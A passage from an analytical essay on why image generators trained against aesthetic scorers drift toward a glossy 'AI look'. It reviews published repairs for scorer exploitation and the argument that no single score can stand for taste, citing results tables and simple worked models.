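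Suppose that making a picture redder adds 0.3 to both scores, while making the skin less waxy adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The scorer on its own would rate the redder picture higher. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the effect of the red and leaves a gain of 0.2 for the better skin.

The subtraction cancels any bias that is equally strong under both phrases, whether or not anyone knows about it. Critics' objection that each of these repairs targets a fault somebody has already noticed is therefore less true of this one. But a bias tied to one of the phrases remains. If the scorer had learned to associate "realistic" with blurred backgrounds, for example, the subtraction would not remove its preference for blur.

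Shen and colleagues' method also trains the early steps of image generation, not just the last few, which mainly refine texture and color. They add known noise to a finished image, which lets them recover the image from any step in one calculation. To test whether the choice of steps matters, they trained three generators on different parts of the process and showed annotators one image from each generator for each of 200 prompts. If any image looked too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, the annotators marked the worst one as hacked. Training only on the last quarter of the noise levels led to significantly more hacked images.

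They then ran a larger human evaluation with FLUX.1 [dev] as the starting generator and HPSv2.1 as the scorer for every method. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators graded the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The table gives the percentage of images graded "excellent", the top level.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
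|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Shen and colleagues, without the subtraction | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Shen and colleagues, full method | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

All the methods without the subtraction raised the HPSv2.1 score, but none raised the share of images that were excellent overall. The small drop in that share with DRaFT could be chance, but the larger drops with other methods look like scorer-only exaggeration. With the subtraction, the score ended where it began, while the share of images with excellent realism became nearly five times as large. Training on early steps can't explain much of this improvement, because the version without the subtraction also trained on them.

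These results seem to conflict with the test by Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose raters clearly preferred the generator trained on HPSv2. But those raters only chose between two images, whereas Shen and colleagues used annotators whom experts had trained and calibrated to grade images against set criteria, including detail and realism. FLUX.1 [dev] is also much newer than the generator in the earlier test, so it may have had fewer gross errors for HPSv2 training to correct. Shen and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but its advantage is so large that bias seems unlikely to explain all of it.

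The method takes 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO, and the GenEval score fell only from 0.678 to 0.665. Its main weakness is that it depends on the scorer responding correctly to the added phrase. "Painting", the most common style word in the scorer's training data, worked best. "Cyberpunk" is rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts and little overall improvement in people's ratings. For scorers that don't use the prompt, Shen and colleagues instead subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image. They acknowledge that scores for noisy images may be inaccurate, but found that this still reduced reward hacking.

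### Larger scorers

Another approach is to improve the scorer itself. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built scorers with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters from vision-language models. The scorer receives a prompt, a new image and a reference image that the generator made before training. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better.

Human evaluators checked how many of the prompt's key elements appeared in the images. Seedream 3.0, a generator from ByteDance, scored 74.1 before training, 74.9 after training against the smallest scorer and 84.8 after training against the largest. FLUX.1 [dev] scored 67.0, 70.7 and 73.6 under the same three conditions. On pairs of images from other datasets, the largest scorer predicted people's choices with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the smallest.

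The scorer's size seems to have mattered more than the change from a plain score to a comparison. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer, Seedream reached 80.7 when the scorer gave a plain score and 81.6 when it made a comparison with a reference image. Larger scorers also take more compute to run on every training image, and a smaller version of Seedream gained less from them. Increasing the scorer from 8 to 26 billion parameters raised the smaller version's result by 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the full version.

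Wu and colleagues say that they have resolved reward hacking, but their evidence is indirect. They take low variation in scores as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring images, and they found that late in training, scores varied more between images when the scorer was large. But variation in scores is a poor measure of variation in images, because two scorers can give the same images very different ranges of scores. The human evaluators judged whether images matched the prompt, and Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work. Their results are good evidence that larger scorers help a generator follow instructions, but whether larger scorers reduce gloss remains untested.

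### Several scorers at once

Developers also combine scorers, hoping that one will detect flaws that another misses. They usually train on a weighted sum of the scores. Some have used CLIP's bias toward underexposed images to offset HPSv2.1's bias toward oversaturated ones.

Mixing scorers can change the direction of training because opposite biases can cancel, though Shen and colleagues argue that it changes only the size of the rewards. If one scorer adds 2.4 points per unit of saturation and another subtracts 1.2, doubling the weight of the second removes the effect of saturation on the sum. But the mixture then also fails to reward extra saturation when it would improve an image. And if every scorer rewards a feature, the sum will too, whatever positive weights the developer chooses. Smoothness may well be such a feature, since several popular scorers seem to reward it.

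Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show how scorers conflict. They trained a generator for 400 steps to raise its CLIP score, which rose by 7.3%. Its scores from two human preference scorers, HPS and the newer HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. They also trained generators on weighted mixtures of CLIP, HPS, HP and ICT, a measure of how well an image matches its text. Ten annotators then compared the results with those of their own method.

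| Ba and colleagues' method compared with | Share preferring their method |
|---|---|
| Untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 76.3% |
| Training on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| A weighted mixture of all four scorers | 79.6% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures imply that people would choose the generator trained on HP alone over the untrained one about 67% of the time, but the generator trained on the mixture only about 45%. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/93, which suggests about 93 judgments per comparison, so the true rate for the mixture could easily be 50% rather than 45%. Adding weaker scorers to HP seems to have cancelled its benefit.

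Ba and colleagues call HP and ICT strong scorers because they predicted people's choices with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. HP, ICT and part of the test data all came from the group's earlier work, so the ranking may favor those two scorers. The human comparisons still suggest that training on HP produced images people liked better.

### A limit for each prompt

A good picture of a parking lot may never reach the aesthetic score of an ordinary sunset. If training always pushes for a higher score, it will look for other ways to raise the parking lot's score once the real improvements have run out. Ba and colleagues blame much of reward hacking on this. They point out that earlier methods minimize

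$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where R_k is the score from scorer k, w_k is its weight, and C is a target that is the same for every prompt.

They have a good point about prompts, but the problem with this formula is that it keeps pushing for a higher score no matter how high the score already is. The shared target, C, can't be the cause because it is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. Giving each prompt its own C would therefore not change training.

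Their repair does supply such a level. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the scorers rate them. The researchers keep an image unless another scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The remaining images form the Pareto frontier for that prompt. Training then moves the scores of the weaker images towards the frontier. A technique called optimal transport matches images with points on the frontier to minimize the total squared distance. Because the penalty is a squared distance, the push weakens as an image approaches its target.

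Since this stage takes its targets from the generator's own images, they are little better than what a developer could get by generating 50 images and picking a good one. This keeps the scores within a range the generator could reach before it learned to exploit the scorers.

A second stage relaxes the limit. GPT-4o checks images at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse, guided by descriptions of earlier failures. When it finds them, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This is automatic early stopping for one scorer at a time. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. Once only the strong scorers remain, the frontier moves up as the images improve, and the method relies on those scorers being right.

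Preparing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each training step took 3% longer. The trained generator beat the untrained one on both HP and ICT for 48% of images, but on all four scores for only 17%, so most images still involved a trade-off between scorers.

### A full pipeline

Companies use several of these repairs together. The fullest account comes from Lee and colleagues, the developers of Krea 2, who start limiting the influence of scorers before any training against a score. They argue that aesthetic filters are biased and may rate deliberate blur as poor quality, so they use aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images from the pretraining data, never to train the generator more heavily on high-scoring ones. They also remove AI-generated images, which they say bias the generator even in small numbers.

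After fine-tuning the generator on hand-picked images, Lee and colleagues train it on pairs of preferred and rejected ones. Most of this stage uses synthetic pairs, but the last part uses only human judgments, which Krea collects in-house from people who know the model's weaknesses. This stage has no separate scorer to exploit, but at first the generator still drifted from its starting distribution and began to produce fine-grained artifacts. The training objective rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected images, and the generator often widened it by making both less likely, at different rates. Lee and colleagues added a term to reduce the drift, so limits on training can matter even without an aesthetic scorer.

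The final stage is reinforcement learning with four rewards. The main reward comes from a Bradley-Terry scorer for general aesthetics. The second measures prompt-following, using a judge model and a rubric that splits each prompt into separate requirements. For "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall", the judge might check whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, and whether it is leaning against the wall. An image can't make up for a missing bicycle by being pretty, at least on this reward. The third reward covers text rendering, and the fourth covers structural errors such as extra fingers, much like the artifact scorer that Hong and colleagues built.

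Krea also trains a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short prompt into a detailed description for the generator. Part of its reward comes from the quality of the resulting images, and Lee and colleagues found that such a model can learn a single safe, high-scoring style. A user who asked for a cat would then get much the same kind of picture each time. To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences between the images in a group. They tried reducing the weight of this reward as training went on, but the images quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout.

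An engineer can reasonably count this as a success, since the developers found a fault, added a term to correct it and kept the variety. But the term limits the collapse without removing its cause. The other rewards still favor the house style, so the generator's output depends on a balance between weights that somebody has to choose. We would expect this from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum.

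Krea 2's developers say it ranks among the top ten models on the text-to-image leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, so a pipeline with this many restraints can still produce a competitive generator. But this is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no results for versions trained without one of the rewards. We therefore can't tell how much each repair contributed, or whether the hand-picked images did more to prevent the AI look than all the rewards together.

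### Retraining the scorer on new images

Most of these repairs still depend on somebody having seen the problem. Krea's team built its artifact scorer because generators had produced malformed hands, and GPT-4o checks for collapse using past examples. Strong optimization may produce a new fault that nobody has thought to look for. The engineers' best reply is that they can keep retraining the scorer on the generator's latest images, so that a new fault shows up in the training data soon after the generator begins to exploit it.

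In the worked example, new ratings at an average saturation of 1.6 gave a line that pushed the generator back towards less color, but the timing matters. If the developer keeps β at 0.08 and trains against this line until the generator reaches the new optimum, saturation drops to −0.8, and another round takes it to 4.0. Each line is accurate for the images people have just rated, but the generator then moves far away from them. (Keeping the old ratings in the data would dampen these swings.)

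If the developer refits the line after every small step, saturation settles at 0.8, where average liking is 1.84. Without the penalty, saturation would settle at 1.0, where people's liking peaks. Frequent retraining can therefore make even a crude scorer safe, as long as people keep rating the new images.

*CoRe* (2026) describes this kind of frequent retraining for video. The scorer gets five to ten updates for every generator update, which is practical because only its last layers change. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training with a fixed scorer but stayed near zero with the retrained one. The scorer measures this gap, so the result is weak evidence that the videos look better. *CoRe* also acknowledges that a generated video can match a real one's score without matching its quality.

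Mao and colleagues retrain PickScore only when the generator's images score higher on average than a set of reference images, which they take as a sign of possible reward hacking. They then train the scorer to rate the references above the generated images. People preferred the results to those of Flow-GRPO with a fixed PickScore 70% of the time, though the paper describes this figure as a judgment of image quality in one place and of aesthetics in another. Mao and colleagues say that some bias remained and that PickScore still tended to sacrifice image quality.

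The reference images in this study came from another generator, Qwen-Image. The retrained scorer therefore learned to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from Stable Diffusion 3's, and training pushed Stable Diffusion 3 towards Qwen-Image. If Qwen-Image's pictures are glossy, the retraining will reward gloss. The procedure also treats a generated image as worse than the references even when people would like it better, so it may undo a real improvement as readily as an exaggeration.

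Using new human ratings would avoid this problem, but it would require paying people to judge images throughout training. The new ratings would correct a scorer that rewards more saturation than the raters like. But if the raters choose the oversaturated picture when they see two side by side, each round of retraining will reinforce the higher score it receives.

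## The view that no single score can stand for taste

Pluralists deny that people share a single taste that a scorer could learn from enough good ratings. Most of the engineers' repairs depend on that assumption. Two people who type the same prompt may want different pictures, and one person may want a cheerful picture today and a bleak one tomorrow. Even a perfect model of average preference would then misjudge what some people want from some requests.

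Making the score depend on the prompt partly answers this objection, because a single scorer could then in principle give a bleak picture a high score when the prompt asks for one. But if two people disagree about pictures for the same prompt, a scorer that sees only the prompt and the pictures must be wrong about at least one person's taste.

### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether scorers and generators follow requests for pictures that most people would call bad. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four qualities, such as lighting, color or emotion, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad version of each quality. Their poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (2026), includes a request for a pizza that looks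 blurry, noisy and flat.

Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, then judged which picture fit the rewritten prompt better. Its judgments agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Guo and colleagues gave the rewritten prompt and both pictures to the scorers and counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture Qwen3-VL had chosen.

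| Scorer | Agreement with Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L, not trained on preferences | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L, not trained on preferences | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, although it predicts ordinary choices better than most other scorers. Guo and colleagues argue that the prompts can't be too hard to understand, since BLIP and CLIP handled them, so training on preferences must have caused the failures. That inference is reasonable for HPSv2.1, which is a version of CLIP, but weaker for HPSv3, which starts from a different model.

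PickScore complicates the argument because it is also a version of CLIP trained on people's choices, yet it agreed with Qwen3-VL about as often as GPT-5 did (85.3%). One possible reason is that PickScore learned from people who had typed the prompts themselves and knew what they wanted. HPSv3 learned largely from people judging prompts they hadn't written, and Ma and colleagues told their raters not to consider only how well the picture matched the text. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by changing who rates the pictures and what they are asked.

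The test is also unbalanced. The published accuracy figures imply that the picture made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs or more, so a scorer that always favored the uglier picture would have done very well. The table shows which scorers can give an unconventional picture the higher score, but it is a poor measure of how well they judge the match between pictures and prompts in general.

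DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 [dev] trained to raise its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, did especially badly. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. The next table shows how much each generator's average HPSv3 score fell on the rewritten prompts, which describe unconventional pictures. HPSv3 scored both the ordinary and the unconventional pictures against the original caption, so the score measures conventional appeal, and a larger fall means the pictures lost more of it.

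| Generator | Further training | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | – | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 4.4 |
| SDXL | – | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 5.2 |
| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 4.9 |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 2.8 |
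| Nano Banana, from Google | Not public | 9.4 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that aesthetic training conflicts with following instructions. The DanceFlux comparison strongly supports this, but the other two are mixed. Playground followed the rewritten prompts less often than SDXL, yet its score fell slightly more, probably because its ordinary pictures were prettier to begin with. The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion kept much more of its polish than the original did, but a statistical test gave no evidence that it followed the prompts less often.

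The results for faces are easier to interpret. Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana make pictures of happy people and then edit only the emotion. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one 81% of the time. BLIP made that mistake 4% of the time. They also had generators draw people with a stated emotion and used BLIP to score how clearly the face showed it. FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.50 for happy faces and 0.51 for angry ones. DanceFlux, which started out as FLUX.1 [dev], scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones. This is good evidence that training against the scores made happy faces happier and angry ones much less angry.

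### Photographs and paintings

The rewritten prompts combine flaws at random, and few artists would ask for such combinations. So Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. The photographs came from AVA, a dataset drawn from the same contest site as most of the LAION predictor's training images. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the unusual style and one that left it out. A generator made a clean picture from the caption without the style, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the caption with the style.

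HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, although they lacked what the prompt asked for. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13 for effects that imitate old film. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.9-point gap means more than 99% of people would choose the clean picture. HPSv3 also predicts a spread for each score, which would lower this figure somewhat. Guo and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the pairs, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone who asked for a grainy photograph would pick the clean one. This looks like an error in predicting what people want, as well as a conflict between average and individual taste.

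They also scored about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS research collection. The average was 5.86, which would rank the paintings tenth of twelve if they were added to the eleven generators in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73.

These numbers are weaker evidence than the phot​ograph test. The ratings behind HPSv3 compare pictures made for the same prompt and constrain only the differences between their scores. The data therefore don't determine how a painting with one caption should score against a generated picture of something else. The photograph test avoids this problem because both pictures share a caption.

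Across these tests, language models wrote the prompts, selected the photographs, captioned the paintings and decided which answers counted as right. The human check shows that Qwen3-VL judges whether a picture fits a prompt about as well as people do, but not that people would like the picture or that many users make such requests.

### Value capture and reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues object to making average preference a goal that overrides what a user asks for. They don't call this a technical failure, and they accept that average preference exists as a statistic and that the scorers do what their developers intended.

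Guo and colleagues base part of their case on value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for cases in which a simple number replaces a richer value in people's thinking. For example, a student may start to care about the grade average instead of what it was supposed to measure. Guo and colleagues think aesthetic scores are a clear example, since the aim of training shifts from making beautiful images to making images that score high. This is true of the generator by definition, because the score is all it receives. It is a separate claim that people's own values change too. That may have happened to developers who choose between models by their scores, but we would need to know whether they also look at the images.

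Guo and colleagues also worry that users adapt to the generator, which they call reversed alignment. Their poster describes two ways this could happen. Someone who asks for blur or grief and keeps getting a glossy picture may come to think that good output is glossy. And if polished pictures fill people's feeds, audiences may get used to them, and the next scorer, trained on their choices, may rate polish even higher. Both are plausible, but neither the paper nor the poster tracks users over time. Complaints about the AI look suggest that exposure can also put people off.

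Guo and colleagues respond to the objection that blur and noise are simply flaws that a generator is right to avoid. They argue that only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, while brightness, emotion and realism are matters of style. Even blur can convey movement or mood. Their argument is convincing for the photographs, where someone chose the effect.

Another objection is that a generator needs some default, and that the default should be what pleases most people. Guo and colleagues mostly agree, as long as the generator departs from the default when a user asks for something else. They also deny that serving unusual requests makes ordinary pictures worse, and they cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as generators that handle both kinds of request well.

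That answers the objection, but it also supports the engineers' view. If one generator can serve both kinds of request, the problem lies in particular scorers and how developers use them, and a better scorer might fix it. Both generators are closed, however, so we don't know whether their developers trained them against a single score. The tests show clearly that some popular scorers override requests, but not that people who make the same request want different things, which is the part of the pluralists' case that a better scorer couldn't resolve.

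### Who the raters are

An average also depends on whose judgments it includes. Each of Ma and colleagues' newly rated pairs had between 9 and 19 raters, and about 89% of the raters were aged between 18 and 40. To qualify, raters had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had judged. Someone whose taste differed sharply from the artists' would probably have failed this test.

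Ma and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which confidence in the majority's choice was at least 95%. Guo and colleagues argue that this throws away disagreement, which is where unconventional preferences would show up. The filter does reduce disagreement, but they overstate its effect when they say that HPSv3 trained only on such pairs. According to Ma and colleagues' breakdown, the filter applied to 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. Another 620,000 came from random samples of older datasets and from choices by users of the image generator Midjourney, and the breakdown mentions no such filter for these. The filter also allows some disagreement, since one pair had a confidence of 98% even though one of its nine raters disagreed.

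Ma and colleagues found that LAION's aesthetic predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained a similar one on 20,000 images of their own and used it to choose real photographs for HPSv3's training data. HPSv3 is therefore less likely to have inherited LAION's particular biases. But keeping only high-scoring photographs would still tend to leave out grainy or blurred ones, which may be part of the reason HPSv3 scored such photographs from AVA so low.

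The LAION predictor has a much narrower base. Taylor and colleagues traced its history through public documents, code and a video by its creator, Christoph Schuhmann. The photographs it was trained on had about 210 ratings each, all from members of an English-language contest site between 2002 and 2012. The AI-generated images averaged 1.2 ratings each. These came from 294 people, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of them. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. Schuhmann chose each dataset's weight by what looked best to him.

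Taylor and colleagues compare this history with what the predictor scores highly. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No work from the museum's African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic departments reached that level. The predictor seems to give higher scores to flat pictures of recognizable scenes, and many works in those departments are objects such as pots and carvings, so the result doesn't have to mean that it penalizes a culture's style. European sculpture and decorative art did almost as badly, with one work out of 37,709 reaching 6.5.

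The results for individual painters are harder to explain that way. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Among LAION's web images, those above that cutoff had captions mentioning women more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men less often. Taylor and colleagues connect this to a long tradition of Western art made for male viewers. A simpler possibility is that the contest site and the sites LAION collected images from had many well-lit portraits of women. Both explanations could be true, since that tradition may have influenced which portraits people chose to take and upload.

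An average rating hides disagreement just as a Bradley-Terry score does, even with many raters. AVA therefore includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and its paper reports that photographs with a wide spread tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor learned from the averages alone, so it could not tell a dull photograph from a divisive one with the same average.

The contest votes create another problem because people judged each photograph against others on the same theme, and photographs on themes such as fear got lower scores. A predictor that ignores the theme could learn that frightening pictures are worse. This can't explain HPSv3's preference for happy faces, since HPSv3 learned mainly from comparisons, but it shows that a bias against dark subjects can arise even if no rater holds it.

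Taylor and colleagues want developers to use descriptive measures instead of a better universal scorer. For example, a measure could rate how photorealistic a picture is without treating more realism as better. These measures would make it clearer what kinds of pictures a generator tends to produce. A developer who trains against them would still have to decide how much realism to aim for, so the developer or the user would make the judgment of taste instead of the scorer.

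### What averaging does to a picture

Krea's developers made a related argument in 2025 when explaining how they built FLUX.1 Krea. Pooling many people's judgments helps with goals that have a right answer, such as correct hands and legible text, but they think it does harm when the goal is taste. Suppose one person loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A generator tuned to either person's choices could please that person, but one tuned to their pooled choices would please neither.

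A small model shows when this is right. Let s be the amount of detail in a picture. Half of all users want s = 0, the other half want s = 1, and each person's liking falls with the square of the distance from that ideal. Average liking is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-1)^2 = -\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The average is highest at 0.5, which nobody wants, and everyone loses ¼ compared with a picture made for them. A scorer that learned these preferences perfectly would still push the generator to 0.5.

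Pairwise choices also favor the compromise. If everyone compares the compromise picture at 0.5 with one at 0, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, people who want 0 would pick the compromise 44% of the time and people who want 1 would pick it 68% of the time. Averaged across the two groups, it wins about 56% of its comparisons against either group's ideal. A generator can therefore win preference tests with a picture that isn't anyone's favorite.

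If the groups differ in size, the smaller one loses more. Suppose 80% of users want 1 and 20% want 0. The value with the lowest average loss moves to 0.8, where each user in the majority loses 0.04 and each user in the minority loses 0.64.

The compromise depends on people tolerating pictures close to their ideal. Suppose instead that they are picky, and that liking follows a bell curve around each ideal, with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Everyone's liking for a picture at 0.5 is then only 0.14. For a picture at either ideal, half the users have a liking of 1 and the rest almost none, for an average of 0.50. The best single picture therefore suits only one group, and if one group is larger, it suits that group. So pooling can produce either a bland compromise or the majority's style, depending on how quickly liking falls with distance from the ideal.

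Averaging people's preferences can't favor a picture more extreme than everyone's ideal. If a feature such as color is already stronger than the highest ideal in the group, weakening it a little brings the picture closer to what every person wants, so the average liking rises. This holds for any number of people, as long as each person's liking falls steadily on both sides of their ideal. Averaging therefore predicts blandness rather than exaggeration. If a generator's colors are stronger than anyone wants, the cause must be something else, such as a scorer that extrapolates past its data. If many people want colors stronger than those in ordinary photographs, the average will favor strong colors too, but because of their taste rather than the averaging.

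Averaging is a good explanation for the AI look's safe compositions and for the middling style that appears whatever the prompt. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, a short second-hand summary, reports that Krea found a bias toward symmetry, soft textures and bland composition in public preference data. Bland composition fits the averaging explanation well. Soft texture fits only if some people want very little texture, and averaging doesn't easily account for waxy skin.

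The choice of raters explains other features better. Blurred backgrounds may reflect the taste of photographers on one contest site, and cheerful faces may reflect the preferences of raters who had no reason to want sad ones. Neither explains much of the saturated color and heavy gloss.

Filtering for agreement may connect the blandness with the gloss. If raters split evenly over how much detail a picture should have but nearly all prefer slightly glossier pictures, the filter removes pairs that differ mainly in detail and keeps pairs that differ in gloss. A scorer trained on the remaining pairs would have little evidence about detail and a clear trend toward gloss, so strong training would push gloss the hardest. This mechanism is a guess, which Ma and colleagues could test by training one scorer with the filter and one without.

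Krea tuned FLUX.1 Krea to a narrow taste, and Black Forest Labs calls the model "opinionated", yet it did well in that company's general preference tests. This result counts against the view that pooled ratings are the best way to please people in general. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model also followed unusual requests better than the other FLUX models. But Krea started from a raw version of FLUX that had not been through the usual preference training, so the narrow taste may explain only part of these results.

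### A scorer for each person

Giving each person their own scorer would remove the whole loss of ¼ in the detail example if each scorer's estimate of that person's ideal were exact. If the estimates are right on average but typically off by an amount e, the average loss is e², which is below ¼ only when e is below 0.5. A personal scorer is therefore better than the compromise only if its typical error is less than half the distance between the two groups, and the error may be larger than that when each person has given few ratings.

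Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) measure the gain most clearly, in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with around 15 people rating each image. Their scorer, PAMELA, uses the image, the prompt, a description of the user and a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. A new user has no such list, so the system finds the earlier users who liked the most similar images and blends their lists.

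PAMELA was tested on 27 new people to measure how often it correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher. It was also tested on average ratings.

| Scorer | One person's ratings | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

HPSv3 predicted average ratings better than individual ones, as pluralists would expect. PAMELA improved on its predictions for individuals by 2 points. Some of this gain could come from training on images by the same two generators, but the improvement for average ratings was much smaller, so at least part of it seems to come from predicting personal taste. The gain is still small, and so was the group of people studied. A general scorer already captured most of what PAMELA could predict about one person's taste, which suggests either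 that tastes overlap considerably or that 15 or so ratings reveal little about how someone differs from the rest.

Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to adjust prompts, and they report that people preferred images optimized for them to images optimized for someone else. This is better evidence for personalization than the accuracy figures because it tests the images people would receive.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) reports a bigger problem for general scorers. The researchers asked 75 people to rank sets of four images made from the same short prompt. In pairs from these rankings, PickScore predicted people's choices 52% of the time, HPSv2 43% and ImageReward 36%, while guessing would give about 50%. But the researchers had removed sets that were unlikely to divide people, so the test makes tastes look more varied than they are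 in everyday use. They also measured PickScore's accuracy at 51% on choices from the Pick-a-Pic data, where its developers had measured 70.5%. This gap shows how much a scorer's measured accuracy depends on which pairs a test includes and how it counts ties.

In their own scorer, PIGReward, a vision-language model looks at a person's past choices and writes down why the person might have preferred each image. It then uses these notes to create criteria for that person, scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the results. The researchers say it is more accurate than existing methods. The explanations also let users see what the scorer has inferred about them, although a plausible explanation of a choice needn't be the real reason for it.

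A simpler approach is to keep the existing scorers and learn how much weight each should get for a given person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this with a few comparisons per user and reports that the personal mixture predicts choices better than the best single scorer. Part of the evidence comes from simulated users whose preferences were weighted mixtures of the same scores, so success there was likely. The study also uses real choices from Pick-a-Pic, which is a fairer test. However, a personal mixture, like any weighted mixture, keeps any bias that all its scorers share.

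A personal scorer may still miss an individual's taste. PAMELA's description of a user includes age, gender and nationality. For someone with few ratings, the scorer may rely heavily on these and predict what other people of the same age and country tend to like. A person with unusual taste for their group would then be no better off than with a single score averaged over everyone.

A personal scorer is still a learned score, and it has far fewer ratings from each person than a general scorer has from everyone. A generator trained hard against it would therefore soon produce images that are poorly covered by its ratings. Maerten and colleagues used theirs only to choose better prompts, which is a mild form of optimization, so its behavior under stronger training is unknown. Because it learns from what someone has liked before, it could also keep favoring the same style long after that person's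 taste had changed.

Learning each user's own taste would not necessarily solve the problem that Guo and colleagues found, either. A person who nearly always likes bright, cheerful pictures may need a grim one for a book cover, and a scorer that had learned this person's taste perfectly could still give it a low score. Guo and colleagues want users to be able to set how strongly a generator applies any learned preference, which would help here even if the preference were the user's own.

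## The view that people like the exaggerated image

Another explanation for glossy pictures is that people choose them. Scorers learned from people's choices, so a generator that raises its score may be giving people more of what they picked. On this view, the AI look is mostly an exaggeration of features that both appeal to viewers and earn high scores.

The view that people like the exaggerated image has considerable support. In the test by Prabhudesai and colleagues, paid raters clearly preferred the generator trained on HPSv2 to the untrained one. Public leaderboards rank generators by the same kind of quick choice, in which visitors see two images made from one prompt and vote for one. The people who complain about the AI look may be a vocal minority, and they may object to knowing that a machine made the picture rather than to how it looks.

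Leaderboards support this view less strongly than they seem to, because they rank whole models, which also differ in how well they follow prompts and draw hands. According to their vendors, FLUX.1 Krea and Krea 2 both did well in human votes, although their developers had worked to avoid the exaggerated look. If those accounts are accurate, a model can lose much of the gloss and still win votes, but the results don't show whether voters liked it for that reason.

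### Paintings without labels

In blind comparisons, people judge pictures without being told which ones AI made. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known works by famous artists with 50 pictures in similar styles from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator released in 2022. They asked 127 university participants which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI. They told a separate group of 137 that a computer had generated one picture in each pair and asked them to identify it.

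The first group chose the generated pictures significantly more than half the time, and the second group identified them better than chance. The effect was larger for preference (0.48 standard deviations) than for detection (0.31).

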